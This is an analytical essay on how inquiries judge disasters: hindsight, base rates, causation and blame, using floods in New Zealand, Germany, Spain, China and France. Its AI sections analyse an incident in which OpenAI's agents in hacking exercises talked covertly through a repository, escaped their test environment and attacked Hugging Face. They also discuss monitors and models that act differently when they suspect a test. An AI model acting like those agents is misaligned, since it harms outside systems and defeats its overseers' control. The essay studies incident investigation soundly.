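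The council's code of practice offered a better standard. It required staff to open a river mouth in certain conditions, including when the mouth had moved too far from its ideal position. "Too far" is open to argument, but it depends on where the mouth was, not on whether a flood followed. The reviewers cited this rule in their chapter on the law but did not apply it when they criticised the council's decision.

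The council replied that a new gap lasts only if a rising river scours it out, so digging before any rain is forecast achieves little. Forecasters had predicted no notable rain for Wairoa until Monday, and they expected rough seas at the same time, so the council thought the chance of success was "marginal at best". The reviewers answered that this showed the need for a different approach. That is a fair criticism of how the council managed the bar over several years, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that officials decided badly that weekend.

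The reviewers could have strengthened their case with some arithmetic. The council's first attempt to open the bar in 2022 cost about NZ$30,000. If a flood would do NZ$3 million of damage, which is probably a low guess, an attempt is worth making if it has even a 1 per cent chance of preventing one. But if the council was right that a rising river was needed, the chance may have been close to zero before Monday. The reviewers could not easily judge this because they had not commissioned their own engineering advice. They also did not report how often no flood had followed when the gap was in a bad position and heavy seas were on the way.

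The charge of optimism bias is based mainly on a meeting on the Tuesday afternoon. By then the council's modelling showed that Kopu Road, beside the river, would flood in the worst case. Wairoa's emergency controller pointed out that the gap was poorly positioned, and someone mentioned that a second forecasting agency might be expecting more rain than the one the council used. The reviewers wrote that the others at the meeting dismissed these concerns. The council disputes part of this account and says that no minutes record what the controller was told.

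Even if the reviewers described the meeting accurately, one low forecast before a flood cannot establish a bias. They would have had to compare the council's expectations with what happened over many storms, including those in which it dismissed similar worries and no flood followed. They noted that the council's usual forecaster had also underestimated the rain during Cyclone Gabrielle, but two storms are too few to establish a bias.

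The review's foreword opens at 4 a.m. on the day of the flood, with the controller waking to her baby's cries and finding an email about the rising river. The council objected that this was subjective. The scene conveys effectively what the flood meant to people, but it fixes the outcome in readers' minds before they have learned anything about the decisions.

The criticism about sharing information is much stronger. The council did not give Wairoa's leaders its worst-case forecast in the days before the flood. Passing on a forecast takes almost no effort, so it was worth doing even if a flood was very unlikely, and an investigator could have said so on the Tuesday. The same goes for the email that the council's flood forecaster sent to 48 recipients at 3:59 a.m. without telephoning anyone, which the protocol allowed. The reviewers sensibly criticised the system and not the forecaster, since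 anyone could have predicted that some recipients would be asleep.

### The alert of 27 June

In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI assessed its own decisions and wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is surely true, but OpenAI avoided the question of whether those signals should have triggered one.

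OpenAI's staff saw some of the signals at the time, not only in hindsight, including the agents' message board in late May. On 27 June, an alert flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks which network connections other machines have left open. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym exercises and worked out that the agents were using a software repository both as a message board and as a route into the wider network. The on-call staff still advised letting the evaluation continue.

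That advice is defensible. Agents in a hacking exercise will try to hack things, so a port sweep there is weaker evidence of trouble than it would be elsewhere in a company. When the advice was given, the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away, and the agents eventually reached the internet through a separate flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

But the responders had found much more than a port sweep. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating with each other and getting past the limits of their test environment. To estimate how dangerous this was, an investigator should compare it with other confirmed cases of agents crossing such limits, not with every port sweep the tool had ever flagged. The breach rate could easily be ten times higher among the confirmed cases.

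An investigator who wanted to judge the decision fairly would need to know:

- what the on-call staff knew, including whether anyone had told them about the sighting in May;
- what OpenAI's rules said about stopping an evaluation, and who had the authority to do it;
- what else they could have done, such as cutting off the repository while the evaluation waited;
- what stopping would have cost in lost work and delay;
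- how many similar alerts OpenAI had received, what staff did about each one, and what happened next.

OpenAI's report answers few of these questions and does not say how many similar alerts there were. METR and Redwood Research could not provide the missing information because the alert fell outside the period they had agreed to examine.

An investigator would also need to look at later decisions, and not give the June alert most of the attention just because it came first. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had created an unauthorised account in the repository and gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the repository offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By then the company had far stronger evidence of danger than it had on 27 June, though it had also closed the holes it knew about. Resuming may turn out to be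 harder to defend than continuing after the June alert.

Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company expanded that system after studying the incident, so the system should be expected to catch it. A monitor that flagged everything would also have caught it. To judge the new system, outsiders need to know how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong.

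### An invented example with 200 alerts

In an invented example, an AI developer's monitoring tool raises 200 similar alerts in a year, and the on-call engineer lets the work continue after each one. A breach follows four of the alerts. The base rate, which is the share of comparable signals followed by a real breach, is therefore 4 in 200, or 2 per cent.

An engineer who expected nothing to happen after any particular alert was 98 per cent likely to be right. It is tempting to conclude that anyone who blames the engineer has fallen for hindsight, but the base rate alone can't show this. It also matters how much a breach would cost compared with stopping. If *p* is the chance of a breach, *L* the loss that stopping would avoid and *C* the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when

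*p* × *L* > *C*.

With *p* at 0.02, *L* must therefore be more than 50 times *C*. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors got their 10 per cent threshold from a version of it that the American judge Learned Hand had proposed for negligence cases.

Suppose that each stop costs $20,000 and always prevents the breach if one is coming. The table compares a smaller and a larger breach.

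| | Breach costs $600,000 | Breach costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with cost of one stop | 30 times | 100 times |
| Cost of stopping after all 200 alerts | $4 million | $4 million |
| Loss avoided by preventing 4 breaches | $2.4 million | $8 million |
| Better policy | Continue | Stop |

In the right-hand column the engineer was correct to think a breach unlikely and still wrong to carry on. So correcting for hindsight does not by itself excuse inaction. It gives investigators a fairer estimate of the probability, and they still have to ask what was at stake. (If stopping prevented only half the breaches, the loss from a breach would have to be more than 100 times the cost of a stop, and the right-hand column would only break even.)

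Investigators cannot do this calculation without the 196 alerts after which nothing happened. An inquiry that starts from the four breaches will find an ignored alert before each one, and the alerts will look like an excellent predictor. It would find the same thing if 80 per cent of alerts led to a breach. Investigators have to ask for the uneventful alerts specifically, and early, because a company has little reason to keep them.

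Four breaches are also too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 5 per cent, which puts the break-even point between about 20 and 180 times the cost of stopping. One developer may never have enough breaches to narrow the estimate, which is a good argument for pooling records across companies.

Staff usually have cheaper options than a full stop. In the example, if a half-hour pause cost $1,000 and gave staff enough time to identify and prevent a real breach, it would be worthwhile for any breach costing more than $50,000. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if an alert pages them and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. A future investigator will therefore have a definite trigger that the organisation chose before anything went wrong, which Bush's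 team lacked at Wairoa. But the rule also gives tired staff a reason to declare an alert false just before the deadline, so OpenAI should have them record why they dismissed it and check a sample of those records later.

### The cost of false alarms

Stopping after all 200 alerts would mean stopping for 196 false alarms. Besides the lost work, this could teach people to ignore the next alert, as many in Joplin had learned to do. Weather services have worried about this for decades. Roughly three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

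The best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), who studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences between the areas. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

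Surveys of people's behaviour have produced less consistent results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people were less likely to take protective action in counties with more false alarms, even though they had little idea how many there had been. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found no such link. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied coastal residents after two hurricanes threatened the Carolinas in 1996, and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated.

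False alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence is too mixed for that harm alone to justify withholding a warning. The harm may be greater inside an AI company, because an on-call engineer may see several alerts in one shift, while a household hears a tornado siren a few times a year. Hospitals are a closer comparison, and nurses who hear alarms all day become slower to respond to them.

Inquiries tend to neglect the burden of false alarms because governments rarely order an inquiry after an unnecessary evacuation. Investigators see the cases where nobody gave a warning and recommend warning more often. Before they recommend a lower threshold for warnings, they should estimate how many extra false alarms it would produce and who would have to deal with them.

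The cost-loss rule can include this harm as part of the cost of stopping. If lost attention raised the cost of each stop in the invented example from $20,000 to $30,000, the break-even cost of a breach would rise from $1 million to $1.5 million. The developer facing $2 million breaches should still stop every time, but it would also do well to buy a better monitoring tool.

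## Would a different decision have prevented the harm?

How bad a decision was does not determine how much harm it caused. Suppose an official sleeps through an alarm on a night when every phone mast in the valley is already down. The lapse is disgraceful, but it may not have caused any deaths, because a warning sent to mobile phones would not have arrived. A careful forecaster may reasonably think a flood unlikely and issue no warning, and fifty people may die whom a warning would have saved.

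Investigators need a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one decision or condition been different, to find out whether a decision mattered. Courts need it because they generally can't hold someone liable for a death that would have happened anyway, and governments need it to choose which faults to fix first, since some cause more deaths than others.

### From an earlier warning to a life saved

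An earlier decision to warn saves a particular person only if several things then go right. The message has to go out promptly. The person has to receive it, believe it and act on it, and there must still be time to get away. In an invented example, an investigator gives these five steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each assuming that the previous steps succeeded. The chance that the earlier decision would have saved the person is

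0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36.

Each step was likely to succeed, but the person would probably still have died. If each figure could be off by 0.1 in either direction, however, the chance of survival could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.65.

Suppose that 100 people died and the same figures apply to all of them. The earlier decision would have saved about 36 people on average, but the investigator could not name one who would probably have lived. There is at least a one in ten chance that it would have saved nobody, because if the message doesn't go out promptly, nobody receives it in time. So "would an earlier warning have saved lives?" and "would it have saved this person?" can have different answers, and much of the argument over the Ahr valley flood is about which question matters.

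### The night of 14 July 2021

The flood killed 135 people in the Ahr valley. Jürgen Pföhler, the elected head of the Ahrweiler district, had overall responsibility for disaster protection. The district's fire and disaster inspector, a volunteer, led the technical command that ran the response. These times come from Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 23.04.2024* (2024), in which the state justice minister described the prosecutors' reconstruction of the night to a parliamentary committee. KATWARN is a warning app for mobile phones.

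| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:34 | First KATWARN message warns of local flooding and tells people to avoid cellars, underground car parks and riverbanks |
| 17:40 | The technical command takes over the response |
| About 19:00–20:00 | Pföhler is present at the command |
| 19:35 | Second KATWARN message also tells people to avoid ground-floor flats |
| About 21:00 | The command recognises the danger to the towns on the lower Ahr |
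| About 22:04 | The command declares the highest alarm level |
| 23:09 | The command recommends that people leave buildings within 50 metres of the river |
| About 2:00 | The flood wave reaches a home for people with disabilities in Sinzig, where twelve residents die |

The command never had an accurate picture of the whole valley. Most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz, and nobody was responsible for combining what callers said with the reports from the valley. Mobile reception in the command's rooms was very poor. The command also had no duty roster, so who turned up when the pagers went off was a matter of chance.

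A committee of the state parliament investigated in public while the prosecutors were working, and finished in 2024. Its majority, from the parties in the state government, put most of the blame on Pföhler and the district's poor preparation. The opposition Christian Democrats, Pföhler's own party, also blamed the state government.

By then two ministers had resigned, though nobody had to prove that either could have saved a life. Anne Spiegel, the state's environment minister during the flood, left the federal cabinet in April 2022 after an outcry mainly over a long family holiday she had taken soon after the flood. Roger Lewentz, the state interior minister, resigned that October when police helicopter videos from the night of the flood surfaced and cast doubt on his account of how little the authorities had known.

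### Why the prosecutors closed the case

The Koblenz prosecutors had to prove that a different decision would have prevented the harm. They investigated Pföhler and the technical commander for negligent homicide and negligent injury. Up to 100 police officers at a time worked on the investigation, interviewing more than 300 witnesses and analysing 11,000 emergency calls. The prosecutors dropped the case against both men in April 2024.

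The prosecutors still found that Pföhler had never set up a proper command staff and that the district lacked an adequate plan for running a large emergency. They said he was obliged to be with the command throughout the operation and had in effect abandoned his responsibility. The warnings were partly late, not clear enough and not sent through the best mix of channels, but the prosecutors did not hold this against the two men personally, because neither knew how large the flood was.

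The case failed on causation. Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz's *Rechtliche Gesichtspunkte*, a legal memo from the chief prosecutor's office, explains the test for someone accused of failing to act. Investigators take the events as they happened, replace only the breach of duty with the proper conduct, and ask whether the victim would still have died. The breach need only have been one cause among several, so the accused can't escape liability just because the flood was also a cause. But there must be a probability bordering on certainty that the proper conduct would have prevented the death. Showing that the breach increased the risk isn't enough, and any remaining doubt favours the accused.

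The prosecutors applied this test to each failure. Their expert on disaster management, Professor Gißler, said that a sound command system would have improved the chances of preventing deaths, but that nobody could say by how much. He also thought a simulation would need too many facts that nobody could now recover, and that hindsight might bias it.

The prosecutors pointed to how people had responded to the warnings they got. At a campsite in Dorsel, firefighters told people to get to safety, and some went back for their belongings. Fire chiefs described residents who stood ankle-deep in water and still refused to leave. Other people died in cellars and garages where they had gone to rescue their property, and many older people seem to have been asleep. For many of the dead, investigators could no longer establish where or how they had died.

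Gißler thought that by 21:00, when the command understood the danger, a mass evacuation could no longer have succeeded and might even have killed more people. The command could still have evacuated some streets, but the victims in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler had lived all over the town, and nobody could show that the command would have chosen the streets where they lived.

The prosecutors thought that if Pföhler had stayed, he would simply have followed the technical commander's advice, because he was a local politician without special expertise. This is believable, but it has the awkward consequence that the less a leader knows about emergencies, the less his absence matters and the harder he is to convict. A badly organised district benefits similarly, because it keeps poor records of what happened and leaves experts little basis for judging what a good response there would have achieved.

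### The home in Sinzig

The prosecutors' reasoning is most open to challenge in the case of the home where the twelve residents died. The order to evacuate the area had gone out between 23:30 and midnight, which in theory left at least two hours. Firefighters reached the home at about 2:00, at the same time as the water. The prosecutors accepted that arriving half an hour earlier might have been enough.

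If half an hour might have been enough, it seems an order given at 21:00 could have saved people. The evidence about stubborn householders also has little bearing here, since the residents depended on a carer and the fire service to move them. The prosecutors answered that there had been enough time anyway, and that the speed of the wave surprised everyone at the scene. People who took two hours to act on one order might have been slow to act on an earlier one too. It is therefore quite uncertain whether an earlier order would have saved the residents, though perhaps less so than for any other group of victims. If the standard had been "more likely than not", the prosecutors would have found it much harder to explain why nobody was charged.

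### The case against the closure

Much of the published criticism comes from Hecken (2025), in *Flood disaster 2021*. Christian Hecken is not neutral, since he represents the parents of Johanna Orth, who died in the flood at 22. But he also reports the opinions of several experts, and one of those opinions could considerably change the answer to whether a different decision would have prevented the harm.

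Erwin Zehe, a hydrologist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concluded that by 15:26 it was possible to foresee up to 1.83 metres of water in one victim's flat. The prosecutors had assumed a maximum of one metre, based on a flood hazard map, which in their view did not require an evacuation to save lives. If Zehe is right, the comparison should start at 15:26, in daylight and five and a half hours before 21:00. The argument that it was too late to evacuate is then much weaker. People might still have ignored a warning, and that argument might even be stronger for the earlier time, because the prosecutors also noted that people in floods often react only once they can see the water.

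Hecken objects that the prosecutors were speculating, at the victims' expense, when they suggested that the dead might have ignored a better warning. The prosecutors did have evidence that many people ignored warnings that night, but most of it concerns a different message. If someone stays at home after being told to keep out of the cellar, that doesn't show what they would do if told that the ground floor will be under two metres of water.

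At 20:17 Orth filmed firefighters who were still warning only about cellars, underground car parks and low-lying ground. The KATWARN message about ground-floor flats had gone out 42 minutes earlier, but she did not have the app, and Hecken says very few people could receive its messages in 2021. Orth was awake, within earshot of a warning and had hours to leave, so three of the five steps seem to have been met. It is unclear whether she would have believed a stronger message and acted on it.

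Frank Roselieb, a disaster researcher in Kiel, told the parliamentary committee that no simulation could reach 99.9 per cent certainty, and the prosecutors cited this evidence. But he considers their decision unjustifiable because he thinks they underestimated the importance of preventive measures before the disaster and misunderstood how disaster managers make decisions. These positions are compatible, since he can doubt that anyone could prove the effect of a better response with 99.9 per cent certainty and still think that it would have saved lives.

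Roselieb also described the prosecutors' instructions to their disaster expert as partly leading. The instructions, which Rhein-Ahr-Anzeiger (2024) published, do at least begin with a sensible question about which useful options the command had. Ingeborg Puppe, a law professor in Bonn who specialises in causation, went furthest, concluding that the closure was legally untenable.

The chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz) rejected the families' complaints in October 2025. Its *FAQ* explains that German prosecutors may not bring charges when they think an acquittal is more likely than a conviction, even to get the evidence heard in public. It adds that the office was not judging the quality of the disaster response.

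Orth's parents then asked the Koblenz higher regional court to force a prosecution, and the court's refusal became public in June 2026, according to Express' *Eltern von Opfer (22) kämpfen vergeblich*. The judges rejected the 4,156-page application as inadmissible because its statement of the facts did not meet the legal requirements, as Burhoff (2026) explains in *StPO II*. They therefore did not rule on the prosecutors' view of causation.

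The parents have since taken the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that investigators failed to pursue important leads, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach Katastrophe* (2026) reported on 29 October. On 2 December a state ministry filed a disciplinary suit against Pföhler (Rhein-Zeitung's *Ahrtal-Flutkatastrophe*, 2026), seeking to take away his pension for breaches of duty (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Ahrtal-Flut*). A disciplinary court can punish a breach of duty without deciding whether it caused any deaths, so the suit avoids the obstacle that ended the criminal case. More than five years after the flood, no criminal court has tried anyone over the deaths.

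The prosecutors were probably right about the law, at least for most of the victims. But "not provable" does not mean that a different decision would have made no difference. Their own expert thought a better command system would have improved people's chances, which is reason enough to build one. The criminal case in Valencia raises the same question of causation.

### Running an AI incident again

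Flood investigators can model how the water would have behaved if a different decision had been made. At Wivenhoe, for instance, engineers used computer models to estimate river levels under different releases from the dam. But investigators can't replay a flood to see how residents would have responded to a better warning. In an AI incident, the agents whose behaviour is in question are software, so investigators can in principle put them back in the same situation with one condition changed.

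METR has proposed that after serious incidents, independent researchers should run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and find out whether the agents would have gone further in slightly different circumstances, The Decoder reported. For the Hugging Face attack, investigators could change the exercises, since METR estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be hacked in the way the exercises required. If the agents attacked outside systems only when they were stuck on impossible exercises, removing those exercises would be an easy and effective fix. Investigators could also keep the exercises and remove the message board.

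METR wants to examine training to find out why a model was disposed to attack, since changing the model's surroundings won't explain that. Researchers would use an AI model to search the training data for similar behaviour and count how often it occurred. The search could show, for example, that the developer had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, but the model might have behaved the same way without those rewards.

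The direct test, which researchers call an ablation, is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, investigators have much better evidence that the data contributed to it. They would also want to retrain a second copy with a similar amount of unrelated data removed instead, because any retraining changes a model a little.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which seems short compared with the four years the Ahr case spent with prosecutors.

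### From reruns to a probability

Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that makes an AI agent ask for confirmation before deleting records, and the agent deletes a customer's records. Investigators then run the agent 100 times without the safeguard and 100 times with it. The agent deletes the records in 40 of the runs without the safeguard and in 4 of the runs with it. What is the probability that the missing safeguard caused the original loss?

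The original run was one of the harmful ones, so it belongs with the 40. If the safeguard never causes harm itself, it would have left 4 of those 40 losses in place and prevented the other 36. The probability is therefore

(0.40 − 0.04) / 0.40 = 0.90.

Assuming that the safeguard never causes a loss can only make the 0.90 estimate too low. If the safeguard sometimes caused a loss, perhaps by confusing the agent, then some of the 4 losses would have come from runs that would otherwise have gone well. The safeguard must then have prevented more than 36 of the 40 losses. For a different safeguard that caused many losses while preventing many others, the formula could badly understate how often the safeguard's absence mattered.

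Chance is a bigger problem. The second set had only 4 losses, so the true probability could plausibly be from about 0.73 to 0.96. With 1,000 runs in each set and the same rates, that range would narrow to roughly 0.86 to 0.93.

English and American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and 0.90 easily meets that standard. A safeguard would meet it by cutting the losses from 40 to fewer than 20. German civil courts usually require a judge to be firmly convinced, though some special rules are more lenient. For example, in LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Endurteil v. 15.05.2025* (2025), a Covid vaccine case, the regional court noted that a preponderance of probability is enough when a patient seeks information from a drug's manufacturer.

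A probability of 0.90 might well be too low for a criminal conviction. Ceon Broughton was convicted of manslaughter after he did not get medical help for his girlfriend, who had taken a drug at an English music festival. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt help at 90 per cent. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2020 because the one in ten chance that she would have died anyway left room for reasonable doubt. A probability of 0.90 would also fall short of the Koblenz prosecutors' standard. To reach 0.99 in the invented example, the safeguard would have to reduce the losses to 4 in 1,000 runs.

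More reruns would measure the 0.90 more precisely but would not push it towards certainty. Investigators can sometimes get stronger evidence by using the original run. They could restart the agent from a saved copy of its transcript, just before it deleted the records, and add the safeguard there. If the agent then stopped in 499 of 500 runs, they would have much stronger evidence that the safeguard would have prevented that particular loss. This method is also closer to the German test, which keeps everything as it was except the breach.

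### What can go wrong with a rerun

Investigators can trust a rerun only as far as it reproduces the original situation. Hugging Face and OpenAI have both fixed security holes since July, so investigators would have to rebuild the old systems, flaws included, and isolate them so that the agents couldn't attack anyone again. The agents also influenced one another through their messages, so small early differences could lead to a quite different outcome. Investigators would therefore need to rerun the whole group many times.

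Rerunning an incident enough times to compare outcomes can be expensive. If one run of the whole group of agents cost $50,000 (an invented figure), 100 runs with a condition changed and 100 without would cost $10 million. Restarting single agents from saved transcripts would be far cheaper, but would miss most of the agents' effects on each other. Retraining a large model from the beginning could cost much more than either. Investigators might repeat only the last stage of training or train a smaller model, but they would then have to argue that the result applies to the original model.

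Models may also recognise that they are in a test. A sealed copy of the internet has odd gaps, and an agent that notices them might behave unusually well, or might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real. A newer model may have read about the incident during training. Investigators should check the agents' reasoning for signs of suspicion, though they will find only the suspicions that the agents wrote down. They should report the results with and without the runs in which an agent seemed to suspect a test.

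Some steps leading to an incident depend on people's decisions, which investigators cannot reproduce by rerunning a model. Investigators could test whether shutting off OpenAI's software repository on 27 June would have contained the agents. They could not test in the same way whether a clearer alert would have persuaded the on-call staff to shut it off. They would have to rely on asking the staff what they would have done, as flood investigators do.

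Finally, investigators need permission to run the model. When OpenAI agreed terms with METR, it had already locked away the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the outside investigators could not test whether that model would attack again, with or without any of the conditions that might explain the attack. The public model they could run may behave differently.

There are good reasons to lock away a model that has just broken into another company. It is harder to defend keeping it even from investigators working on a sealed machine, because that removes the best means of finding out what went wrong. OpenAI encrypted the model and did not announce that it had deleted it. If the company still has the key, those experiments are still possible.

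## Blame, liability and no-fault investigation

After an inquiry has worked out which decisions caused the harm, it still has to decide how to treat the people who made them. The public usually wants both accountability for whoever failed and fewer deaths in the next flood. Many safety specialists think these aims conflict, because people who fear punishment say less, and investigators can't fix a fault that nobody admits.

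### Does blame keep people quiet?

Until 2001, a Danish air traffic controller who reported a mistake risked a penalty and press coverage. Parliament then made these reports confidential and promised not to punish most people who reported promptly. Within a year, the number of reports filed annually with the country's air traffic control provider rose from about 15 to more than 900. But the same law made reporting compulsory, so the threat of a fine for not reporting probably caused some of the rise. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged controllers after a towed Boeing 747 crossed a runway at Schiphol in front of an airliner that was taking off. Bert Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller, wrote that incident reports then fell by about half.

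Gallagher and colleagues (2006) found some evidence against the idea that the threat of lawsuits discourages candour when they surveyed more than 2,600 doctors in the United States and Canada. Canadian doctors face far fewer lawsuits, so they might be expected to tell patients about errors more readily, but the two groups had similar attitudes and experiences. The researchers suspected that medical culture matters more than the law. However, the survey was about candour towards patients, and doctors may be more or less frank with an investigator.

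The Wivenhoe inquiry also suggests that legal protection isn't enough, because witnesses still have jobs and reputations to lose. Queensland law generally stops courts from using a witness's answers to a commission against that witness, except to prove that the answers were false. The engineers had this protection in 2011, but the commission still spent most of a year relying on a chronology that it later rejected.

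Fear of punishment seems to keep people quiet, at least in aviation, but removing it won't make everyone candid. Even if a blameless inquiry learned more, it would leave out who had the warning and what that person did with it. Bereaved families want to know this, and they can't learn it from a chapter on poor communication between agencies. Voters need the same information to remove a negligent minister. Leaders who failed may prefer that the inquiry blame the system, since then nobody is named.

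Part of the conflict goes away if witnesses can explain their actions in public under a promise that prosecutors won't use their answers. But some families also want punishment, and such a promise can make it harder to convict someone who turns out to have been reckless. Safety specialists usually try to protect honest mistakes and punish recklessness, which they call "just culture". The distinction is sensible, but witnesses must decide whether to talk before they know whether others will judge their conduct an honest mistake or reckless.

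### Valencia and the duty to act

The Valencian criminal case is about what government officials failed to do. In Spain, failing to prevent a death counts as causing it only if the accused had a special duty to prevent it. That duty arises when the law or a contract imposes it, or when the accused created the danger. Spanish lawyers call someone with this duty a guarantor.

The investigating judge, Ruiz Tobarra, regards Pradas, the minister in charge of the emergency, and her deputy Argüeso as guarantors. She accepted a victims' complaint against them but rejected it against three emergency officials below them and the head of the river authority, Crónica Económica reported. Pradas said she was inexperienced and had left matters to the technicians, while Argüeso said he had not known what was happening, according to Orain's *Negligence in DANA management?* In July 2025 the judge again refused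 to charge the head of the river authority, holding that the authority and the national weather agency had supplied enough information (Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025)).

Her case against the two officials goes beyond the late phone alert. She also finds it incomprehensible that they used no other means to warn people beforehand, especially where it wasn't raining (Diari La Veu del País Valencià's *DANA* (2026)). In October 2026 she wrote that there were "clear indications" that they could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city (RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026)). Later that month she argued that all available staff should have been watching the ravines, even from the day before (Crònica Camp de Túria's *La investigació judicial de la dana continua apuntant a la gestió* (2026)).

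The judge could not investigate Carlos Mazón, the former regional president, because he still sits in the regional parliament and only the region's High Court can investigate its members. In February 2026 she asked that court to proceed against him for manslaughter, negligent injury and failure to give assistance. The Olive Press reported that she accused him of "total negligence in the coordination and management" of the floods and called his retreat to a private dining room a decisive factor in the death toll.

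On 16 March the High Court's five judges unanimously refused to indict Mazón. They reasoned that regional law gave Pradas sole command of the emergency, and that a president acquires a specific duty only after declaring a catastrophic emergency, which Mazón never did (Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón*). According to Crónica Económica, the court had cited in an earlier order the principle that nobody is criminally responsible merely because of their post. By June the court had also rejected the appeals (Diari València's *TSJCV Confirms Non-Investigation of Former President for DANA and Upholds Immunity*).

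The principle is good, since without it courts could convict a president for every failure in the region. But the regional law gives leaders a reason to stay away, much as the Ahr prosecutors' reasoning did. If Mazón had declared a catastrophe and then managed it badly, he might now be a suspect. The Valencian parliament could fix this by requiring the president, once a defined trigger is reached, to decide whether to take command.

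On 1 September Mazón's lawyer filed a brief disputing the judge's main theory, that an earlier warning would have prevented many of the deaths. He denied any causal link between the deaths and the acts or omissions attributed to the suspects. He added that no record shows Mazón ordering anyone to change or stop the alert, that staff had written down the essentials of both alerts by 19:45, and that any criminal responsibility would be Pradas's (Ara's *Mazón dismisses that there was a relationship* (2026)).

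These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the late alert caused no deaths, Pradas isn't responsible for them either. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, but the judge replied three days later that the argument clearing Mazón implicated Pradas. She also asked why the brief ignored the second alert, sent at 20:57, which gave better advice but came extremely late. Neither document settles causation. Spanish courts, much like German ones, have usually asked whether the proper action would almost certainly have prevented the death. The judge's order on La Torre therefore matters because it ties the failure to identifiable victims.

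Mazón's position shows how a criminal case can silence a witness. The provincial court let him join the proceedings with the protections of a possible suspect because the investigation might produce evidence against him. Ara's *The judge of the DANA renounces to call Mazón as a witness* explains that the judge then had to cancel her summons to him as a witness, since a suspect need not answer questions. El Salto's *Mazón se escuda en el TSJCV para no contestar preguntas* (2026) reports that in September he also avoided deputies' questions in the Spanish Congress, citing the High Court. But the same criminal case produced the messages, call logs and footage that contradicted several officials, and it has probably added far more to public knowledge than it has suppressed.

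In early December 2026 Pradas and Argüeso were still the only suspects, and nobody had stood trial. In September the judge extended her investigation by six months, so it will run until at least April 2027 (El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses más la instrucción* (2026)). Mazón is still a kind of "potential suspect", according to Marco's *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (2026). The Supreme Court has asked for the High Court's order before deciding whether to investigate him for false testimony (Europa Press' *El Supremo pide al TSJCV el auto sobre Mazón* (2026)). Suspects do talk when they think it will help them. On 26 November Pradas offered to tell the judge about a leaked recording, two days after a former official testified that she had ordered him to obtain it (Público's *La exconsellera Pradas se ofrece al juzgado para informar del audio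 filtrado* (2026)).

In Valencia, blame has fallen on the two people who controlled the last big decision before the message went out, and not on the technicians, the president or the mayors of the flooded towns. *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (Marco, 2026) reports that the judge declined to investigate the mayors because they were not guarantors either. Successive governments never built the flood works that engineers had proposed for the Poyo ravine years earlier, but it would be very hard to convict anyone of that. The regional government itself can't be convicted. Under the Penal Code, public bodies are only subsidiarily liable (TodoAlicante, 2025), which means they pay compensation if a convicted official doesn't.

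### Zhengzhou and La Faute-sur-Mer

China punished far more people after the Zhengzhou flood, and much faster. An investigation team from the State Council, the national cabinet, published its report in January 2022, six months after the disaster. The team counted 380 people dead or missing in the city and found that officials had concealed 139 of these cases. The local weather bureau had issued its first red alert, the highest level, on the evening of 19 July. The city declared its highest level of emergency only the following afternoon, shortly before water flooded a metro line and killed 14 people.

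The authorities disciplined 89 officials and removed the city's Communist Party secretary, Xu Liyi. Police detained eight people from companies involved. The investigators also found problems that predated the flood. The metro company had changed the design of a depot so that it lay lower than planned, behind a substandard flood wall, and less than a third of the money for a programme to help the city absorb rain had been spent on relevant work.

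Blame therefore reached some of the people who had made Zhengzhou vulnerable, but not the central government, which had appointed the team. That omission matters because the concealed deaths are a good example of how fear of punishment can distort reporting. Local officials who expect a high death toll to end their careers have a strong reason to report a low one. Punishing the concealment was right, but it will deter the next official only if admitting the true number is clearly safer.

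In France, criminal judges examined decisions made years before the storm. René Marratier had been mayor of La Faute-sur-Mer since 1989. In December 2014 a court sentenced him to four years in prison for manslaughter and endangering others. The judges found that he had known about the flood risk, kept it from residents, and let builders put houses on low ground behind a dyke. The Court of Appeal in Poitiers upheld the conviction in April 2016 but reduced the sentence to a suspended two-year term and banned him from public office. France's highest criminal court rejected his final appeal in 2017.

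Marratier had helped to create the danger, as well as being the last person to handle a warning. The court could hold him responsible because he had held the same post for two decades and French law gives mayors specific duties to inform and protect residents. It acquitted an official from the state's local planning service. The state's share of responsibility emerged only later, when an administrative court ordered the state, the commune and the association that looked after the dyke to pay compensation.

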